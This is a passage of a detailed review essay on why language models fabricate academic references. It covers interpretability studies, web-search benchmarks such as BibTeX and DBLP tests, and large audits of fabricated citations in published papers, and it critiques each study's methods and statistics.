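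This is a single example, and it concerns a real paper attributed to the wrong author rather than an invented one, but the same mechanism could contribute to invented references. The familiar terms in a question about generative adversarial networks could suppress the model's tendency to decline, even if it has retained few papers on the subject.

### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied recognition in three open models, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out those in between.

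At each token, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite such a list as a sum of a few standard patterns, called directions:

state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a direction and each a is its strength, which is zero for most directions at any given token. For every direction, the researchers compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities. The directions that best separated the two groups did so for all four types of entity and were in the network's middle layers.

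One direction for unknown entities was active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan" and the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", but not on the originals. This is encouraging for references, because many invented titles are altered versions of real ones. Similar directions were active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoffs.

Ferrando and colleagues then added more of the "unknown" direction to Gemma 2 2B's state, and the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the weights made it decline much less often. Adding the "known" direction had only a slight effect overall but led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and the added directions were very strong, about twice the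 size of the model's normal state.

The researchers had found these directions in the pretrained model, before any training as a chatbot, yet the same directions affected whether the chatbot declined to answer. The researchers conclude that chatbot training probably used a distinction the model had already learned from text. If so, a model can contain signs that it doesn't recognise something before it has learned to decline.

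Timing makes these results harder to apply to references. In both studies, the question contained the name, so the model could process it before answering. When a model writes a reference, it generates the title itself and can't process the whole title until it has finished writing it. It might then register the title as unfamiliar, but the format of a reference still makes a venue and a year the most likely continuation. A model that reasons before it answers could drop the entry at that stage.

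### Reading errors from a finished reference

Chen and colleagues, in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for signs of error inside Qwen2.5-32B while it processed complete references. They labelled each field of a reference, fed the text through the model and recorded its internal state at every token. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate from the state whether a field is wrong:

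P(field is wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)))

Here the h values are the numbers in the model's state. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to references whose errors they already knew. They trained a separate probe for each field at each layer and tested it on topics absent from its training data.

When Chen and colleagues tested a probe on the field it had been trained on, its AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92. On another field, the AUC was only 0.46–0.59, which is close to guessing. They conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately.

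This conclusion may be too strong, because author names, DOI digits and years are very different kinds of text. A probe fitted to one might fail on another even if the model had some general signal of error. The separation was also weaker in Mistral-Small-24B, where probes worked noticeably better across fields. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues likewise found that internal signs of hallucination depend on the task and the data. Probes trained on artificial hallucinations generally failed to detect natural ones.

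The probes may also be detecting ordinary features of the text. The year probe did best at layer 2 of 64, with an AUC of 0.83, and got worse in later layers. Early layers mostly represent the words and numbers in the text. Since references with recent dates are wrong more often, a probe could do fairly well from the year alone. The author probe's AUC peaked at 0.935 at layer 46, but it never fell below 0.892, even in the early layers.

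Without access to any model's internal activity, Naser's program separated matched from unmatched references with an AUC of 0.876. It used only features of the text, such as the number of authors, the length of the journal name and the year. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the references and the definitions of an error differ. Naser's program may also have benefited from differences between references from memory and those from the supplied lists. Even so, an AUC of around 0.9 does not by itself show that a probe has found the model's own record of what it has retained.

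Chen and colleagues ask whether errors can be detected before the model produces any output, but their probes read the tokens of a completed field. Their results show that errors are partly detectable after the model has written a field, but don't establish that it has a warning signal before it starts a title.

### Changing the neurons

Probes can only find correlations, so Chen and colleagues also altered the activity of individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. To choose the neurons, they measured how much each of 1.77 million contributed to its layer's output and selected those whose activity best predicted errors in each field of a reference. They repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples and kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of them and whose higher activity was associated with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors,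 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

They then had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or amplified. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. In each condition, they asked for five references on each of ten topics in each of two citation styles, or about 100 references in total. The table shows the accuracy of the field that each set of neurons was supposed to affect.

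| Field | Unchanged (%) | Selected neurons off (%) | Random neurons off (%) | Selected neurons × 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Switching off the selected neurons raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for titles and authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. The change averaged 1 point across the five fields. With about 100 references per condition, a gain of 6 points means around six more correct references, which chance could easily produce.

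The main evidence for an improvement is the comparison with random neurons. The selected neurons did better in four fields and tied in the fifth, with a p-value of 0.062. The researchers attribute the lack of statistical significance to the small number of fields. With the tie left out, doing better in all four remaining fields gives a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

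The control is also puzzling. Switching off a few random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, although even 224 neurons are only about one in 8,000. The model may be very sensitive to small changes, or the accuracy figures may vary a lot for other reasons. Either way, a gain of 6 points is hard to interpret.

Amplification had clearer effects. Accuracy in the targeted field fell in all five cases, whether the researchers doubled the neurons' activity or quadrupled it. But they did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so some of the decline may come from general disruption. When they quadrupled the activity of the title neurons, the share of correct authors fell to 0% and the share of correct DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like a general breakdown than a specific increase in invented titles.

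The neurons weren't specific to their fields in other conditions either. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it slightly. Quadrupling the DOI neurons' activity gave the highest accuracy for both years (57.7%) and venues (52.6%), although the researchers had selected those neurons because their activity was associated with errors. The interventions show that these neurons affect what the model writes, but not that they cause hallucinations in particular fields or that switching them off would make a model's references reliable.

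### A signal the model does not use

A successful probe shows that a model's state contains information about errors. Researchers extract this information using correct labels and a calculation of their own, which the model may not perform in any later step. For example, a model's state has to represent the year 2024 when the model processes it. A probe can learn that references from 2024 are often wrong, but the model may use the year only to continue the text.

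Pretraining does little to teach a model to use such information to express doubt. Later training can teach this, as the results from Gemma 2 suggest, or discourage it if right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses. Some newer models do express more doubt about papers they are unlikely to know. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "uncertain" much more often for recent references than for older ones.

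To find out whether a model uses such a signal when it writes references, researchers would have to measure it during generation, both before the title begins and just after it ends. They could then strengthen or weaken the signal within its normal range and count how many invented and real references the model leaves out. As a control, they would make an equally large change in a random direction. If changing the signal made the model drop more invented references than real ones, and the random change did not, that would be good evidence that the signal helps the model abstain.

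## Tests with web search switched on

A model that can search the web can look up a paper instead of remembering it, so tests with search switched on help show what causes false references. If missing knowledge were the only cause, access to the right records should remove nearly all the errors. Any that remain must arise later. The search may miss the paper, the model may copy the record incorrectly, or the page it finds may be wrong.

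### Open questions with search on and off

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models open-ended research questions and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. A program then checked whether each cited work existed with the details given and whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Search | Claims with a faulty reference (%) | Claims the source does not support (%) |
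|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Off | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | On | 6.4 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0 | 29.5 |

Web search reduced the number of faulty references, including corrupted ones, by about four fifths. It did less to improve how well references supported the claims they were cited for, partly because the models could not open many papers that were available only as PDFs.

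Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, by asking it how the magnetic moments line up in 18 materials. When answering from memory, the model cited titles that led to no indexed paper for 25% of the arrangements the researchers could check. Among its citations to existing papers with abstracts, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time, compared with 7% for an agent that searched repeatedly and read full papers. On an overall score from 0 to 1, the model got 0.548 from memory, 0.676 when the prompt included the abstracts from one literature search, and 0.839 as the full agent. Citations make up 15% of that score, so it mostly measures whether the answers were right.

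GhostCite seems to contradict these results. The average share of invalid references rose from 52.7% to 54.8% when search and step-by-step reasoning were switched on. But the rate changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models, which suggests that the third-party search setting did very little. The largest increase, from 75.8% to 94.5%, was for ByteDance's Seed model. Seed's overall rate across both settings was 78.6%, which implies that only about 15% of its usable references came from runs with search on. GPT-5's increase of 16 points is harder to dismiss, but either search or the added reasoning could have caused it.

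### Asking for 931 papers by name

The most detailed test of search is in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch chose 931 real papers, gave three models the title and first author of each, and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a plain-text format for references. The models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each used their developer's own search tool.

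The test used 393 popular papers from 2010–2022, 347 little-cited ones from 2015–2025, and 191 recent ones from 2025 and 2026, drawn from AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Since every prompt named a real paper, the test measures how often a model corrupts a record or substitutes another paper's record, not how often it invents a paper when it can choose what to cite.

The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. With about eight scored fields per entry, independent errors would have left about 23% of entries fully correct, so the errors cluster in certain entries. The most common error was leaving a field blank, which happened in 10.1% of fields. The models got another 3.5% partly right, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper.

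The next table shows the percentage of correct fields for each group of papers.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Little-cited | 81.4 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| Recent | 56.9 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 65.0 |

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, so search did not remove the disadvantage that obscure and new papers have in closed-book tests. The share of fully correct entries fell from 60–68% to 23–39%, depending on the model.

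### Which fields and models did best

| Field | All papers (%) | Popular (%) | Recent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 79.8 |
| Entry type (article, conference paper, etc.) | 91.1 | 99.4 | 72.4 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 67.0 |
| Venue | 87.6 | 97.4 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 52.2 |
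| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 59.3 |

The high score for authors means little, because the prompt supplied the first author and only that surname had to match. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell to 79.6%. The prompt also supplied the title, and most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting. The 50.9% figure therefore counts small title differences as errors but ignores mistakes in co-authors' names.

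Page numbers were least accurate for recent papers. Some journals put an article online before they assign its page numbers, so the web page a model found may not have listed them.

Gemini got the most fields right, at 88.9%, compared with 81.4% for GPT-5 and 80.4% for Claude. But Claude had almost as many fully correct entries as Gemini, about 53%. Claude left the most fields blank, and GPT-5 invented the most details. A blank is safer for users because it is easier to notice than a wrong number.

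### Another paper's record, or one wrong detail

One of the two error patterns that Rao and Callison-Burch describe is whole-entry substitution, in which the model returns the record of a different paper. For example, when asked for a 2016 cancer study by Yamashita, GPT-5 returned another 2016 study of the same disease, with the same first author but a different title and journal.

The other pattern is an isolated error in an otherwise correct record. Gemini got the title, authors, year and venue of "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks" right but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized the paper's length but not its position in the volume. Copying the wrong page range from a web page would produce the same error.

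They infer substitution from errors that occur together in the same entry. When the venue was wrong, for example, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. But blank fields count as wrong, and they were ten times as common as details from another paper. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, only 14 had three or more fields from a different paper, while 895 had one or two faulty fields. The other 463 fell in between. Whole-entry substitution was therefore rare, and many of the clustered errors are probably incomplete records.

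### Memory or poor indexing

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they search. In their account, a model often finds the right paper and then writes its details from memory. They acknowledge that the developers' software doesn't show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it. Search engines may also have indexed the newest papers poorly, which would lower accuracy even if the models copied everything they found.

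In one of the researchers' own checks, GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training cutoff was October 2024, so neither group should have been in its training data. The researchers attribute the drop to poor indexing, which makes it hard to treat the larger gap between popular and recent papers as a measure of memory.

Memory also doesn't work well as the main explanation for the differences between models. Claude had the latest cutoff of the three and the lowest accuracy on recent papers, while Gemini, with a cutoff of January 2025, scored 83.4% on them. Most of the details must have been available somewhere, and Gemini either found them more often or used them better. It consulted a median of only eight sources per entry, compared with 50 for GPT-5.

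In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with web search and found that differences between the five companies supplying them explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality. The researchers point to the companies' search systems, but each company also trains its own models, so the result can't separate the effect of the search system from that of the model.

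The results for little-cited papers are stronger evidence that memory matters. When GPT-5 and Claude later looked papers up in bibliographic databases, 9.2% of lookups for little-cited papers failed, compared with 10.6% for popular ones. The databases covered both groups about equally well, yet the models had done 10.7 points worse on the little-cited papers. Better memory of the popular papers could explain this, although obscure papers may also be harder to find through ordinary web search. For recent papers, 14.7% of lookups failed, a small difference compared with the drop in accuracy.

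GPT-5 can write good entries from memory. It skipped the search for 49 papers, 48 of them popular, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. For the popular papers it did search for, its accuracy works out at about 93%, so search seems to have helped even with well-known work.

The scoring may exaggerate the problem with recent AI papers. The answer key was meant to accept the details of a preprint as well as those of the published version, but it listed a preprint for only five of the 247 AI papers first sampled. Computer scientists post preprints far more often than that. A model that found only the preprint could lose marks for the venue, year and DOI even if it copied them correctly.

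Researchers could tell copying from recall by changing a page number in the records the search returns. A model that copies would give the altered number, and one that relies on memory would sometimes give the original.

### Copying a record in a separate step

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested whether a database could repair the entries. Their program, clibib, sends a title, link or DOI to a server running the reference software Zotero and returns the stored record. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude used clibib while they searched. This corrected 43.4% of the errors but made 4.8% of the correct fields wrong.

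In the other version, the model first wrote its entry with ordinary web search. Software then fetched the database record, and the model compared the two entries with all its tools switched off. If the titles matched, it had to replace its own details with those in the record. Across all three models, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct became wrong.

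The separate step helped because the model only had to copy a DOI from a record, rather than find it among search results or recall it. Accuracy rose most for issue numbers (22 points), DOIs (15 points) and page numbers (13 points), which are hard to infer from the rest of a reference.

The researchers credit separating searching from revising, but the separate step also looked up each paper using the link or DOI from the benchmark's own data, while in the combined version the model had to find one. That would explain why GPT-5 corrected 57% of the details taken from other papers in the separate step but 15% in the combined version. The answer key also drew partly on the same Zotero server, so some of the improvement may only reflect agreement with a shared source.

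Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, isolates the copying step more cleanly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to produce BibTeX entries for 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It either used web search, searched the DBLP index and wrote the entry itself, or searched DBLP and had the index export the entry directly to a file.

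| Result (%) | Web search | DBLP, model writes entry | DBLP exports entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Details or authors missing | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Wrong details | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |

With DBLP, the model identified the right paper about equally often under both methods, so the 36-point difference comes from writing the entry. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to the model rebuilding records from memory. But memory would probably have produced some wrong details, and Szeider found only missing ones. The model may not have seen all the missing details, because Szeider's description of the search results mentions DOIs and venues but not volumes or pages.

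With web search alone, the model altered details. For instance, it changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and made up page numbers when it found none. Direct export from DBLP prevents such changes. DBLP also supplied the answer key, so every correctly identified paper automatically counted as fully correct.

### Links that lead nowhere

Models with search can still invent web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links given by ten systems. A link counted as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rate ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports.

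Some of the links counted may have been real, because the count would include any page that disappeared before anyone archived it. A false link can accompany a real paper, so these percentages do not measure how often references are fabricated.

Rao and colleagues then gave models a tool that tests links. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ended below 1%. The small model GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing links it had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

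### False references on the web

Tay argues that academic search tools have largely solved the problem of fabricated references, and describes one design that does so. The database gives every stored passage an identifier, and the model writes only the identifier of the passage it is citing. Ordinary software checks that the identifier exists, then inserts the stored reference. As with Szeider's direct export, the model never writes the authors, title or DOI. The model can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

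This design needs a fixed collection of documents, which general web search doesn't have. The open web also contains false references, which a model can mistake for evidence that a paper exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. ChatGPT replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal, which had only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the paper as false after finding a social media post that exposed it, but its answer changed with the prompt. This single case can't show how often such errors happen.

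When a reader clicks the library link beside a false reference on a journal's website, library software may generate what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request a copy. One reference that Xu and colleagues checked, to an article on detecting tampered computer chips, appeared in Google Scholar's citation records, but its volume and page numbers did not fit the journal and the researchers could not find the article.

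According to Tay, the indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries for references they can't match, which protects the academic tools that search them. The indexes can still attach a false reference to a real paper with a similar title, inflating that paper's citation count. OpenAlex used to list only works with a Crossref record, but it now also takes records from repositories. If it takes in uploads like the Zenodo articles by "Elena Vasquez", an academic search tool could cite one with a valid identifier, and the software's check would pass it.

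## Audits of published papers

Published papers also contain false references, and several research teams have audited papers to count them. Their counts exclude any that authors, reviewers or editors removed before publication.

### 111 million references and a baseline

The largest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. It covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers come from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The servers are arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

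The researchers estimated the hallucination rate by subtracting their baseline:

hallucination rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before 2023

Suppose 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now. Of 100,000 references today, 1,400 would be unmatched and about 400 of those would be hallucinated, but nobody would know which ones. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

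| Source | Hallucinated references (%) | Number in that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 | 8,140 |

The researchers calculated the 2025 total, 146,932, by assuming that these trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, and they seem to have scaled up that part from their sample.

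They call the estimate conservative, mainly because they count only invented titles. They miss real titles with invented authors and false titles that several papers already cite. But the subtraction assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed constant. Papers from 2025 cite newer works than papers from 2021, and databases may not yet list the newest ones. Missing database entries are unlikely to explain most of the rise, which began in 2023 and was larger in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing.

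An audit without a baseline can greatly overstate the fabrication rate. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The software had read the references from PDF text, joined DOIs to the words after them and treated pieces of tables as references. When İlter read the bibliographies from the papers' source files instead, the fabrication rate fell to 0.14%. None of the 939 references flagged by the first version was fabricated. The first version had also extracted nothing from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 real fabrications. Subtracting a baseline, as Zhao and colleagues did, removes errors of this kind if they occur at a steady rate.

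### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz, who led the test of 26 models, also led *Fabricated citations*, a letter that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. His team examined about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central dated from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team looked up the DOI or PubMed number of each reference and compared the record with the cited details. If the details did not match and no database had the title, they counted the reference as fabricated. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers and put the precision of their system at 91%, so roughly 360 may be false alarms.

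The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Review articles had 16.7 per 10,000 and other papers had 10.6. Reviews cite more works, so their higher rate per paper doesn't show that their authors are less careful with each reference.

Zhao and colleagues' rate for the same archive is about 20 times higher. The *Lancet* team verified about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* team did not verify the 28.5 million references that had no DOI or PubMed number. Publishers often add these identifiers when they find a matching record, which an invented work does not have. If slightly more than 1% of the unverified references were fabricated, the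 two rates would match. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real works that are hard to find as fabricated.

### Three audits of computing papers

GhostCite's archive study covers 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Xu and colleagues found 739 invalid references in 604 of these papers. Of those references, 603 were untraceable.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language technology. Software flagged 2,950 papers containing references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv but had titles the software could not match. The researchers checked each flagged paper by hand, stopping at the first false reference, and found 295 papers with at least one. They also counted corrupted references as false if at least two details were wrong.

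| Audit | Earlier share of papers affected (%) | Latest share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 0.04 (2023) | 0.36 (early 2026) |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.89 (2020–2024) | 1.61 (2025) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 0.28 (2024) | 2.59 (2025) |

If the GhostCite conferences (middle row) had kept their earlier rate of 0.89%, about 130 papers from 2025 would have had an invalid reference. The actual number was about 235, so only around 105 of the 604 papers need a new explanation. One untraceable reference, to a paper called "Heimdallr", appeared at a security conference in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

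*Testing Our Foundations*, which used a stricter definition, found hallucinated references only in the most recent papers. The computing-education audit confirmed 30 of 464 candidates as hallucinated references, in 14 papers. At SIGCSE, the field's main conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

Conferences have started to check for references to nonexistent works themselves. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that final checks at ACL 2026 found them in more than 100 accepted papers. They also tested five checking tools on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. The tool that caught the most faulty references (32) also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones, so such tools can't yet replace checking by hand.

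### Scattered or clustered

Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise in unmatched references to many authors rather than a few careless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with 50% or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. However, 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter found were in two papers.

In the *Lancet* results, most affected papers had very few fabricated references, but a paper with one was far more likely than average to have another. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two. The other 246 had at least three each and together contained between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references. If the fabrications had been distributed among papers at random, almost certainly no paper would have had three.

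One would expect this if some authors take several references from a model and others take one or none. The number of false references per paper isn't enough to calculate the model's fabrication rate, because when one of a paper's forty references is false, all forty may have come from a model, or only that one.

### Fields and author teams

Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of hallucinated references in computer science and the social sciences. The social science estimate comes from SSRN and may be less stable than the others, because it seems to be based on only about 40,000 references in August (767 hallucinated references at a rate of 1.91%), roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average.

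The result for computer science is almost the opposite of what closed-book tests would suggest. In Naser's audit, models made the fewest errors on language technology and AI and the most on structural engineering. But published rates also depend on how many authors use a model, so a field with many false references in print is not necessarily one where models are especially error-prone. Computer scientists use models heavily. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated hallucination rate had a correlation of 0.44 with estimated AI use in writing, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

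Papers by single authors and small teams had higher rates of hallucinated references than papers by large teams. In papers with hallucinated references, the last author also had fewer earlier publications than in comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv, 63% on bioRxiv, 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues suggest that newcomers adopt AI tools more readily and know the literature less well, so they find it harder to notice a nonexistent paper. A large team also has more people who might notice one.

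By 2025, these authors were publishing about as much as the others. The researchers see this as consistent with AI raising the output of inexperienced authors. But it may partly reflect normal career growth, because someone with one paper in 2022 can double their output much more easily than someone with fifty.

### Credit to prominent scholars

The invented references are also evidence of which names models produce. In November 2025, a paper in the pharmaceutical journal *DARU* cited a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retractions. The site's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the reference was still there a year later.

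To measure this on a larger scale, Zhao and colleagues linked names in arXiv references to profiles of existing authors. They accepted a link only if the citing paper was close in subject to the author's own work. They could not tell which unmatched references were hallucinated, so they gave each one a probability of being hallucinated. In the earlier example, that probability would be 400/1,400, or 29%. They then estimated how hallucinated references differ from ordinary matching failures.

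Suppose ordinary unmatched references name authors with 40 earlier papers on average. In a month when half of the unmatched references are hallucinated, the overall average is 60. The hallucinated ones must then average 80, because (40 + 80)/2 = 60. This calculation assumes that the ordinary unmatched references stay the same over time.

Names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any author profile. The names that did match belonged to authors with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. The share of men's names was also 6.4 percentage points higher in hallucinated references.

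A model that learned names by repetition would favour prominent authors, but not necessarily more than human writers do. Software that favours likely tokens could strengthen this preference, as it could for famous papers. Suppose three researchers receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the citations on a topic. If the software squared these shares and rescaled them to total 100%, the most-cited researcher would get 78% of the references and the least-cited 2%.

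The linking method may exaggerate the difference. A researcher with 300 papers has worked on many subjects, so an invented reference that uses a common name is more likely to be close to that researcher's work than to the work of a namesake with three papers. A real reference names somebody who did write on the subject, so comparing the two groups doesn't fully remove this bias.

Two other results fit the idea that models choose names by familiarity. The names with no profile could include stock names of the kind models give to fictional experts. In many fields the last author is usually more senior than the first, but this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the hallucinated references. A model that adds familiar names one by one would often fail to put the senior author last.

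The real references in the affected papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues think that models suggested many of these references too, which would be consistent with the preference for famous works that Algaba and colleagues found in GPT-4o. However, the comparison papers matched the affected ones in date, subfield and number of references but not in their authors' experience, and newcomers may cite mostly famous people without help from a model.

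### What a printed reference leaves out

A printed reference doesn't show which model produced it, what the prompt was or whether search was on. The author may not have asked for references at all. In an interview for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz described using a chatbot to polish a commentary and checking the citations afterwards. A journal editor then questioned one of them, a nonexistent reference that the chatbot had added.

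Nor can an audit count the inventions that authors deleted. The rate in print is the product of three quantities:

false references in print = share taken from a model × share of those invented × share of inventions missed

The numbers in this table are made up.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| References taken from a model | 1% | 10% |
| Of these, invented | 40% | 10% |
| Inventions that authors miss | 10% | 30% |
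| False references in print | 0.04% | 0.30% |

Here the model's fabrication rate falls by three-quarters, while the rate in published papers rises more than sevenfold. The rise in the audits is therefore compatible with models getting better.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check bibliographies. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. If that calculation includes real works that the software failed to match, the percentage for nonexistent references is probably lower, since authors have no reason to remove real works.

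The timing of the rise doesn't identify its cause either. The steepest increase in both large audits began in mid-2024. The *Lancet* team points to the 100 to 200 days between submitting a biomedical paper and publishing it, but the rise came at about the same time on arXiv, which has no such delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that new research tools with web search may have contributed. These tools invent fewer references in tests, so they would have to add false ones mainly by supplying many more references overall or by finding false ones on the web.

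Audits also reflect the models in use a year or more ago. The Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by Губайловский, reports that Stanford researchers found almost no invented references from the newest models. That can't hold for every task, because models released in 2026 still invented many references in the closed-book test by Topaz and colleagues.

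### Paper mills and copying

The *Lancet* team names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts, as another possible cause. In one surgical journal, 11 papers from 2025 shared two authors and together contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing tests and gut bacteria. But paper mills existed well before 2023, when the rate was still about 4 per 10,000 papers. Both explanations could be true, since a mill could use a language model to write its references.

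In Xu and colleagues' survey, 39 of 94 researchers said that they paste reference entries without checking them. But copying seems to explain few of the invalid references in the GhostCite conferences. The ten most repeated invalid titles account for only 48 of the 739 invalid references, and the most common of these is the wrong title for AugMix, a real paper.

Copying also poorly explains the worst case in the *Lancet* audit, a 2025 paper on a narrow point of urinary surgery. Of the 30 references checked, 18 were fabricated. Each suited the paper's topic, named real urologists and was dated 2023 or 2024. An author could hardly have found 18 such references in other papers. A person could have invented them, but a language model easily generates references like these.

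The cause of any single nonexistent reference usually remains unknown. Sakai and colleagues found a paper that cited "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. The work does not exist, but Google Scholar had an entry for it and at least one other paper cited it. They conclude that a false reference doesn't prove that the person citing it used AI. A language model may still have invented the title before any paper cited it.

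### From print back into training data

A false reference that appears in one paper probably has little effect on later models, but copying could increase that effect. Suppose a model generates a false reference, one journal article includes it and nine later articles copy it. If a developer collects all ten articles, the training text contains the same authors, title and year ten times. Training then rewards a model for reproducing that reference just as it would if the paper were real and had ten citations.

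The false reference would appear repeatedly in the training text, which normally helps models reproduce real papers. A model might then give it consistently in separate runs, and models from different developers might agree on it, so checks that rely on consistent answers would miss it. The model would be repeating its training data accurately, and Kalai and Vempala's bound would not cover this kind of error, because its simplest version assumes that everything in the training text is true.

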